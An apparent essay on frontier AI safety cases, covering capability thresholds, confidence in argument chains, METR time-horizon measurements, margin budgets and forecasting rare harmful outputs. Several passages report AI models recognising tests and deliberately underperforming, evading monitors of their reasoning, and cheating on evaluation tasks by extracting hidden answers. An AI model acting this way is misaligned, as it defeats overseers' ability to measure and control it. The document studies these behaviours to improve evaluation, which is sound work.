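A structural engineer choosing a margin would start with a target for reliability and work backwards. Developers who follow the template have no such target, because its objective refers only to "unacceptable" risk. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI model meets a numerical limit on risk, and they thought that linking test scores to one would suggest false precision. They admit that a qualitative limit leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

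Their reason is good, but the choice has a drawback. A threshold is "sufficiently" conservative only relative to some tolerable chance of being wrong. Without even a rough figure for that chance, two reviewers who disagree about whether the threshold should be 30% or 20% would have no way to settle it.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which would provide a starting point. Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure causing more than $1 billion in damage must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that 200 technical non-experts a year would seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help. Each attempt could then have no more than about a 1 in 2 million chance of success. The capability threshold would be the level of ability at which the model's help gives an attempt that chance.

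Nobody knows what score on a set of exercises corresponds to a 1 in 2 million chance of success. The number of attackers is also a guess, and if it were 2,000, the permitted chance per attempt would fall to 1 in 20 million. But the calculation can still show that a threshold is too high. If experts thought that a non-expert with a model just below the threshold would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, the expected result would be one successful attack every five years. That is 2,000 times the limit, so the threshold would be far too high even if the experts had overestimated the chance of success by a factor of 100.

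Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in risk thresholds. A limit stated in deaths or dollars applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow much more risk from one than from the other without anyone noticing. Considering likelihood can also show that a capability threshold is too strict, for instance because few malicious people have access to the model. But a company that must stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates, and somebody has to weigh possible deaths against the benefits of the technology. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

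This is closer to the template than it first appears. Jonas Schuett is an author of both papers, and both treat estimates of AI risk as unreliable. The remaining choice is how much to write down. A rough risk calculation, with its guesses clearly marked, would give reviewers a reason for choosing one threshold over another, and the safety case's main claim could still be in words rather than numbers.

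In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed numerical thresholds based on a survey of risk limits for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The maximum annual risk that regulators and other bodies tolerated ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The level they regarded as broadly acceptable was usually 100 times lower than their maximum. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively recommended that AI companies set the threshold for level 4, the highest in Anthropic's scheme with a tentative definition, somewhere in the maximum range, and the level 3 threshold at a hundredth of that. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for level 4 would then set level 3 at 1 in a million. Both figures refer to the risk before any safeguards.

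They also objected to thresholds that compare AI with other sources of risk. Anthropic had tentatively placed level 4 at the point where AI becomes the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. By one estimate, the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills over 1,000 people is above 1% even without AI. A model could therefore add a risk 100 times greater than the most permissive limit in the survey before it reached level 4. The permitted risk from AI would also increase if the risk from other sources did.

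The gap between levels 3 and 4 in this proposal is a margin measured in risk, which does not translate directly into test scores. If a small gain in ability makes a disaster 100 times more likely, a model could go from one level to the next in a single update. The maximum chosen as the starting point matters even more, because the surveyed maximums differ by a factor of a million.

### Confidence along a chain of claims

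In the template, every claim is either true or false. Real developers will be more confident about some claims than others, and doubts add up along the chain. The conclusion about the non-expert depends on at least these five claims:

- The risk models include the easiest routes to serious harm.
- The exercises are a good substitute for real attacks.
- The threshold score matches the ability of an apprentice.
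- The test setups cover the ways an attacker could use the model.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of five independent claims, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%, and it falls further with each claim added at the same confidence.

| Confidence in each claim | 5 claims | 7 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
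| 95% | 77% | 70% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| 99.3% | 97% | 95% | 87% |

The five claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, may not be independent. A careless team might get several wrong at once, and the chance that all five hold is then higher than it would be for independent claims, up to 95%. In the worst case, no two claims are ever wrong together, so the reviewer has to add the five doubts, which leaves a 75% chance that all five hold.

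A model can be safe even if a claim in its safety case is false, so a 77% chance that every claim is true is not the same as a 77% chance that the model is safe. For example, testers may miss some of the model's ability, and the model may still be too weak to cause harm. But the argument would then no longer give the reviewer a reason to be confident that the model is safe.

A wider margin helps with part of the chain. It is easier to believe that the testers missed no more than 20 points than that they missed no more than 5. Suppose a lower threshold raises confidence in the elicitation claim from 80% to 95%, while confidence in each of the other four claims stays at 95%. Confidence in the whole chain then rises from about 65% to 77%. Even complete certainty about elicitation would raise it to only 81%, because a conservative threshold does not improve the risk models or the exercises.

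Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in the same template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers build the case, challenge it with counterarguments called defeaters, and judge the doubts that remain. For a small fragment of the case with seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model.

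To estimate how likely each defeater was to hold, they used a version of the Delphi method. Over several rounds, a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel put the chance of the case being undermined at 62% for undisclosed improvements, 73% for attackers having better data and 19% for a scheming model that gets past fine-tuning.

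When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process, the estimates varied by only a few points, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. Barrett and colleagues had first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and its probabilities matched events better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. Questions about secret attackers are harder to check this way. If the figures of 62% and 73% were right and independent, the chance that neither defeater stands would be about 10%. The elicitation claim would then depend almost entirely on the conservative threshold, the part of the template that lacks a method.

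In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, attach little meaning to the overall confidence percentage. They use the numbers to compare versions of an argument and to find where more work would help most.

The method does help reviewers see how much a piece of evidence contributes. If experts were 90% sure before a test that a model could not help a novice, and 92% sure afterwards, the test added only two percentage points. Evidence of a new kind usually adds more than another test of the same kind. Two separate arguments for the same claim can also add a lot. If each has a 77% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is about 95%. Independence is hard to achieve,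 though, as software engineers found when separate teams wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers in general for testing finished models and neglecting how they built them. They also fault this template because Goemans and colleagues placed evidence (monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency plan) directly beneath the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Safety engineers regard that argument as the core of a safety case.

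An expanded version by Barrett and colleagues supplies what was missing. In their invented example, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no such attack would cause more than $1 billion in damage in that time. The second claim relies on past attacks, none of which did that much damage in the first seven days after detection. Writing out the argument makes its weak points easy to see. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, staff may ignore the emergency plan under pressure, and attacks that use AI may be faster than earlier ones.

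The objection about development is harder to answer with a better diagram. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin when development does and to cover decisions such as removing dangerous material from the training data. This would supply a new kind of evidence that test scores don't provide, because a low score is more convincing if the developer also has a reason to expect it. The approach probably works better for the risk of biological weapons than for the risk of cyberattacks, because finding security flaws takes skills close to the ordinary programming skills that developers want their models to have, which makes them difficult to leave out.

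The AI Security Institute had already defended templates in a way that partly answers this criticism. Anyone who uses a test to show that a model is safe is relying on an inability argument, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down makes it easier to see where people disagree and where the argument would fail for a more capable model. The dispute over novel attacks supports this, since Feakins and colleagues could name the exact claim that lacked an argument. They also grant that the AI work has provided a valuable way to think about the risks of deployment.

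That defence assumes that somebody will read the argument critically. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming less certain. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. With less time for review and AI tools that produce coherent documents, a company could now have a complete safety case that nobody there understands. They propose requiring the people who approve a model to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. For the cyber template, one test would be to ask them why the threshold is 30% and not 40%.

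## Measuring the distance to a threshold

The choice between a threshold of 30% and 40% depends partly on how far a model's true ability may exceed its test score. Researchers began to estimate this distance in 2023 by asking how much a model can improve after its main training. They have since worked out how much a score can vary by chance, and have had to deal with models that recognise tests or cheat on them. In 2026, one of the best-known scales for the ability of AI agents ran short of tasks that were hard enough.

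### How much a model can gain after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve an already trained model. These include tools, better prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

Ten extra points on a maths test may be a larger or smaller gain than ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore measured every gain by how much more training computation would produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of computation scores 50%, and scores 60% once it can use a calculator. If a model without the calculator would need 500 units to score 60%, the calculator has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

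| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
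| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If testers missed one such technique, its gain could exceed Anthropic's sixfold buffer on tasks that suited it. Davidson and colleagues also suggested a buffer to allow for improvements that nobody had found yet.

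Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower limits. For example, a small model with tools beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the tools had at least the same effect as a 20-fold increase in computation and could have had a much larger one. Training a model to follow instructions had the same effect as a more than 3,900-fold increase on instruction-following, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, though they thought the figures were informative as a group. A developer can conclude from the figures that the elicitation gap may be large, but has to measure it separately for each dangerous ability.

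More recent estimates often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks in the old and new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, a factor of about 1.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The other three models' horizons changed by a factor of 1.2 or less. These differences were partly due to chance, and they shrank when METR repeated the comparison with three models on a larger set of tasks.

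These ratios are much smaller than the gains from 2023 because both set-ups already let the model use tools and work in many steps. They show how much two competent attempts by one team can differ, so they give only a lower bound on the elicitation gap.

Leaving out a basic method can have a much larger effect. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and found that frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. METR measures the horizons of leading models in hours. The tasks differ, so the ratio is rough, but a tester who prevented a model from reasoning in writing could easily underestimate its horizon by a factor of 100.

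### How much a score varies by chance

If testers had picked different tasks, the same model would have got a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

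Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking exercises, or 30%. The standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 44%. If the threshold is 40%, the model may already have reached it. With the same score on 400 exercises, the interval would be about 25.5% to 34.5%, and the developer could rule out chance as the reason the score is below the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the exercises are independent. Suppose the 40 exercises consist of four exercises on each of ten programs, and the model always solves either all four or none. The test then has only ten independent results. The standard error doubles to more than 14 points, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 58%. (With so few results the formula is only a rough guide.)

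Miller gives a formula for the standard error when some questions are related, and applies it to three real tests. The corrected error was 10% larger than the simple one on the first test, almost twice as large on the second and three times as large on the third, which had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the third test was only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

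Testers can also ask each question several times, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking twice reduces the score's variance by a third, asking six times reduces it by five-ninths, and no number of repetitions reduces it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to get a steadier score, because this can change the expected score. In one of his examples, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

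To find out whether a new model has moved closer to a threshold, testers should compare it with its predecessor question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so this comparison cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. In another of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

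### From task scores to hours

METR's tests consist mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Skilled people attempt most of them first, so METR knows roughly how long each takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

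where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and s here sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If H is 8 hours and s is 1, the model completes a sixth of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours and its 20% horizon is 32 hours. A company that wants dependable work from a model cares about the 80% horizon, but an attacker who can try again after a failure may care more about the 20% horizon. A threshold in hours therefore needs a stated success rate.

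Retries help less than the curve suggests, because success rates vary between tasks of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again won't help with a task the model always fails. But an attacker can often choose among several targets, and may find one the model can handle.

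METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times on the old tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

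The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the sample of people too small and biased to support the results.

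Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for models by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time. This gives some support to measuring a margin as a ratio of hours, at least for task lengths that METR has tested well.

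### Models that hold back

Adding tasks does not correct for a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Suppose a model could solve 60% of 400 exercises but fails half of those on purpose. It scores 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25.5% to 34.5%. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of exercises but not for deliberate failure.

Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A model that recognises a test may still do its best. But a model has to tell tests from real use in order to hold back only in tests, and developers can no longer assume that it can't tell them apart.

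Researchers have tried to detect hidden ability by reading models' reasoning, looking for suspicious patterns of failure, examining the models' internal workings and training them further on correct answers. The results in 2025 and 2026 were mixed. Further training has often recovered abilities that the other methods missed, but it requires correct answers, which testers may not have for the hardest tasks.

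A drop in scores from one model to a more capable successor is another warning sign. Zvi noticed that results on OpenAI's high-level biological tests had fallen slightly, and worried that the new models might be underperforming on purpose. A small drop can also be due to chance, which Miller's question-by-question comparison would help to check. If it isn't chance, the testers still have to find out whether the model lost the ability or hid it.

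A numerical allowance for deliberate underperformance is hard to choose because a model's score does not bound how much capability it might be hiding. A developer needs a separate argument that the model is not deliberately underperforming, and the allowance for elicitation can then cover ordinary shortcomings in the testers' methods.

### When the tasks were no longer hard enough

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that were too hard. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability.

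In May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A developer with a threshold of 40 hours could not use these tasks to show that such a model was below the threshold.

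In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests were checking. Its horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR did not consider any of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

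Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable when measuring ordinary programming. For a safety case about cyberattacks, it could be a mistake, because extracting hidden information from a computer system is close to the ability in question. The developer would do better to record the cheating separately and assess what skill it required.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible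 to measure more capable models, but each one takes skilled people days or weeks to attempt, and open-ended work needs human judges.

### How fast the distance shrinks

In METR's January figures, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. On the older set of tasks, the doubling times from 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. The starting year therefore affected the estimate more than the change of tasks did.

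Many errors in the horizons hardly affect the growth rate. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

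*METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) estimates from recent data that time horizons are growing roughly tenfold a year, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. This is because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computation they used for reinforcement learning, which cannot continue once that share is large. The time horizon without written reasoning has grown more slowly, doubling only about once a year since 2019.

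Newer evidence suggests an acceleration, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to its main result, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation included unreleased models. The index can't be converted simply to hours, but if the growth of horizons sped up in the same proportion, a doubling time of four months would become about two, and a buffer meant to last six months would last about three.

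Some researchers think the tests greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore below about four hours in October, when METR's tests had already produced horizons above 16 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on METR's horizons are badly misleading. Hong tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

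OpenAI's figures differ from METR's more in the level of ability than in its growth. If success follows the curve above with s equal to 1, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the rises from 23% to 46% and from 13% to 35% mean that horizons double roughly every four to five months. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Both findings can be true if models are improving faster at doing a task occasionally than at doing it dependably.

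For cyberattacks, it is risky for a developer to count the difference between tests and real work as extra margin. An attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked, which makes it more like METR's automatically scored tasks than like most office work. OpenAI's success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code, so no single discount for this difference would fit every task. Human uplift experiments are a more direct way to find the right discount.

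### A margin budget

An invented example brings these allowances together. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a model's measured horizon is 8 hours. The margin is a ratio, 40/8, or 5. The developer makes three allowances:

- a factor of 1.5 for better elicitation
- a factor of 1.8 for sampling error
- a factor of 2.8 for six months of growth, if the horizon doubles every four months (2 to the power of 6/4)

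Because the margin is a ratio, the allowances multiply, so the developer needs a margin of 1.5 × 1.8 × 2.8, or about 7.6, but has only 5. If every allowance were used in full, the model's horizon would be about 61 hours.

The developer might object that elicitation and sampling are unlikely to go badly wrong at the same time, and combine the two as structural engineers combine independent errors, by adding variances. On a scale of ratios, this method uses logarithms:

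exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.8)²)) ≈ 2.04

Multiplying this by the factor for growth gives about 5.8. The margin of 5 is still too small, and the model's horizon could reach about 46 hours.

The second method is appropriate only if 1.5 is an outer limit for an error that could go either way. If the developer expects outsiders to improve the model's horizon by a factor of 1.5, that is a known bias and has to be multiplied in full. Growth also has a known direction, so it stays outside the square root in both calculations.

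Using METR's different doubling times with the same allowances for elicitation and sampling gives these results:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Margin required, all factors multiplied | Margin required, first two combined as independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Four months | 2.8 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 11.2 | 8.5 |

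A margin of 5 is enough in only one of the eight cases, the one with the slowest growth and the more lenient method. The safety case should therefore fix the growth rate before the test, so that the developer cannot choose the 196-day figure afterwards.

The developer could test more often. With a four-month doubling time, the margin of 5 would last about three and a half months by the first method and about five by the second. Reducing the sampling error would take much more work. For the margin to last six months by the first method, the sampling factor would have to fall from 1.8 to about 1.18, which would require roughly 13 times as many independent tasks.

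The factor of 1.8 also favors the developer. The upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, sampling error alone would use up the whole margin.

### Checking the margin

The people who calculate a margin may have overlooked something or may want a particular answer, so an outside team can check their work by repeating the elicitation. If the developer measured 8 hours and the outside team gets 12, the difference uses up the whole 1.5-fold allowance, and the developer needs a larger one because attackers may do better still. Close agreement between the teams is reassuring only if they used different methods.

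Outside testers need enough access and time. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and test a "railfree" version of the model as well as the finished one. The railfree version matters because a refusal can look like inability in a test score. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold.

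The companies also had some control over what METR published. OpenAI had to approve the text about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary about Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final version. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, when four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of the report can therefore learn what METR concluded, but can't check much of the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide whether to grant such access.

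Testers can also use tasks that neither the model nor its developer has seen. METR chooses its tools and prompts on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. It keeps some tasks private and, for open models, uses only providers that don't store the data. If a model has seen the answers in training, its score will be too high, which makes an inability argument stricter than necessary. A score that is too low is more dangerous. A developer that knows the tasks might train the model to refuse them, perhaps by accident, which would lower its score but not its underlying ability.

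The allowance for growth needs to be checked differently, by comparing old forecasts with later results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee finds that forecasts made a month earlier, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, were much too conservative for software engineering. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also low. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but METR's estimate in November was about 2.

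Two low forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and a noisy measurement can make a good forecast look bad. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 two months later. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon should have grown from 5.3 hours to about 6.5. METR measured 12 hours, but the interval of 5 to 66 hours includes 6.5, so this result alone could not show that the old trend had failed. A developer would need a series of such comparisons to tell. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the developer should increase the allowance for growth by the typical size of the error.

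### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

A common objection is that a test can never show that a model lacks an ability. One success proves that the model has it, but a failure might only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt, gave up too early or were deceived by the model. If this is right, failed attempts cannot firmly establish how far a model is from a threshold.

A safety case needs good evidence that the people it is concerned with are unlikely to draw out a dangerous ability, not proof that the ability is absent. Similarly, a long run without failures limits a program's plausible failure rate without proving that the rate is zero. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the tests were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and the tests would find it 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing,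 the chance falls to about 2.4%. If the tests would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 11%.

Testers can estimate this detection rate by training a model to hide a known ability and asking a second team, which doesn't know what the ability is, to find it. The estimate applies to a new model only if its hidden abilities are no harder to find than the one in the experiment. This is least certain for a model that recognises tests and has its own way of hiding what it can do.

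The reply also works only if there are tasks that the model fails. If a model solves the hardest tasks available, testers have no failures to interpret. A model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon might get nearly the same score on METR's 228 tasks, although only the first is below a threshold of 40 hours.

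## Rare harmful outputs across millions of requests

A model with a dangerous ability may still refuse almost every request to use it. Its developer needs to know how often the model will comply. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request in a million. Over 100 million requests, the expected number of harmful answers is 100, and if the requests are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

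If a model answers 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 3/p rule from software testing gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit could still produce about 300,000 harmful answers in 100 million requests. If even one harmful answer would be a disaster, and the developer wants a 95% chance of answering all 100 million requests without one, the rate has to be below about 1 in 2 billion. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about 6 billion trials without a failure, roughly 60 times the number of requests the service would answer.

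Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They propose a way to forecast rare failures from a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to failing.

### The prompt and the answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse the same prompt 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If q(x) is the chance that prompt x arrives and e(x) is its elicitation probability, the harm rate per request is

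the sum of q(x) × e(x) over every prompt x

For an ordinary program, e(x) is always 0 or 1, and the formula is the same as the earlier one for software failures. For a language model, the same harm rate can arise in very different ways. Here are three invented chatbots that each give one harmful answer per million requests.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that can produce harm | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
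| Elicitation probability of those prompts | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Average tries a user needs with such a prompt | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that 1,000 prompts, sampled 1,000 times each, reveal a harmful answer | 63% | 47% | 0.1% |

Chatbot C's failures are the hardest to find with a small set of prompts, but it is also the easiest to misuse once someone finds the right prompt. Testers who sampled one answer to each of a million different prompts would have a 63% chance of seeing a failure, whichever of the three chatbots they tested. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly is therefore a poor way to find failures in general, but it lets testers rank the prompts by risk, and the pattern among the riskiest ones may show what a larger set would contain.

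### Forecasting the worst prompt

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one sentence containing harmful information and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model gave to each successive word. This requires no sampling, only a single run of the model per prompt, and it works even for tiny probabilities.

They then convert each elicitation probability e into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which rises as the harmful output becomes more likely. Extreme value theory, which flood engineers use for yearly maxima, suggests a shape for the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume the shape-zero curve from flood estimation, known as the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the scores follow a nearly straight line:

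ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one prompt in n would exceed. They then convert that score back into a probability, which is their forecast for the worst of n prompts.

To illustrate the arithmetic with two points instead of ten, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−6. The size of the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

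| Number of prompts | Exponent | Worst prompt's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 100 million | 1.4 | 1 in 27 |

No prompt in the test produced a harmful output more than about once in a million tries, but the forecast for 100 million prompts includes one that would do so on about 4% of tries. The forecast depends heavily on a few data points. If the one-in-100 prompt had been about three times riskier, the slope of the line would change, and the forecast would be 1 in 92 (about 1.1%) instead of 4%.

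Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests gets a harmful answer:

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

The probability of at least one harmful output can be close to 1 even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. With 100,000 independent prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, it is over 99.99%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

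To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They ran the test on 100 to 1,000 of the queries and used the results to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

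| Forecast | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

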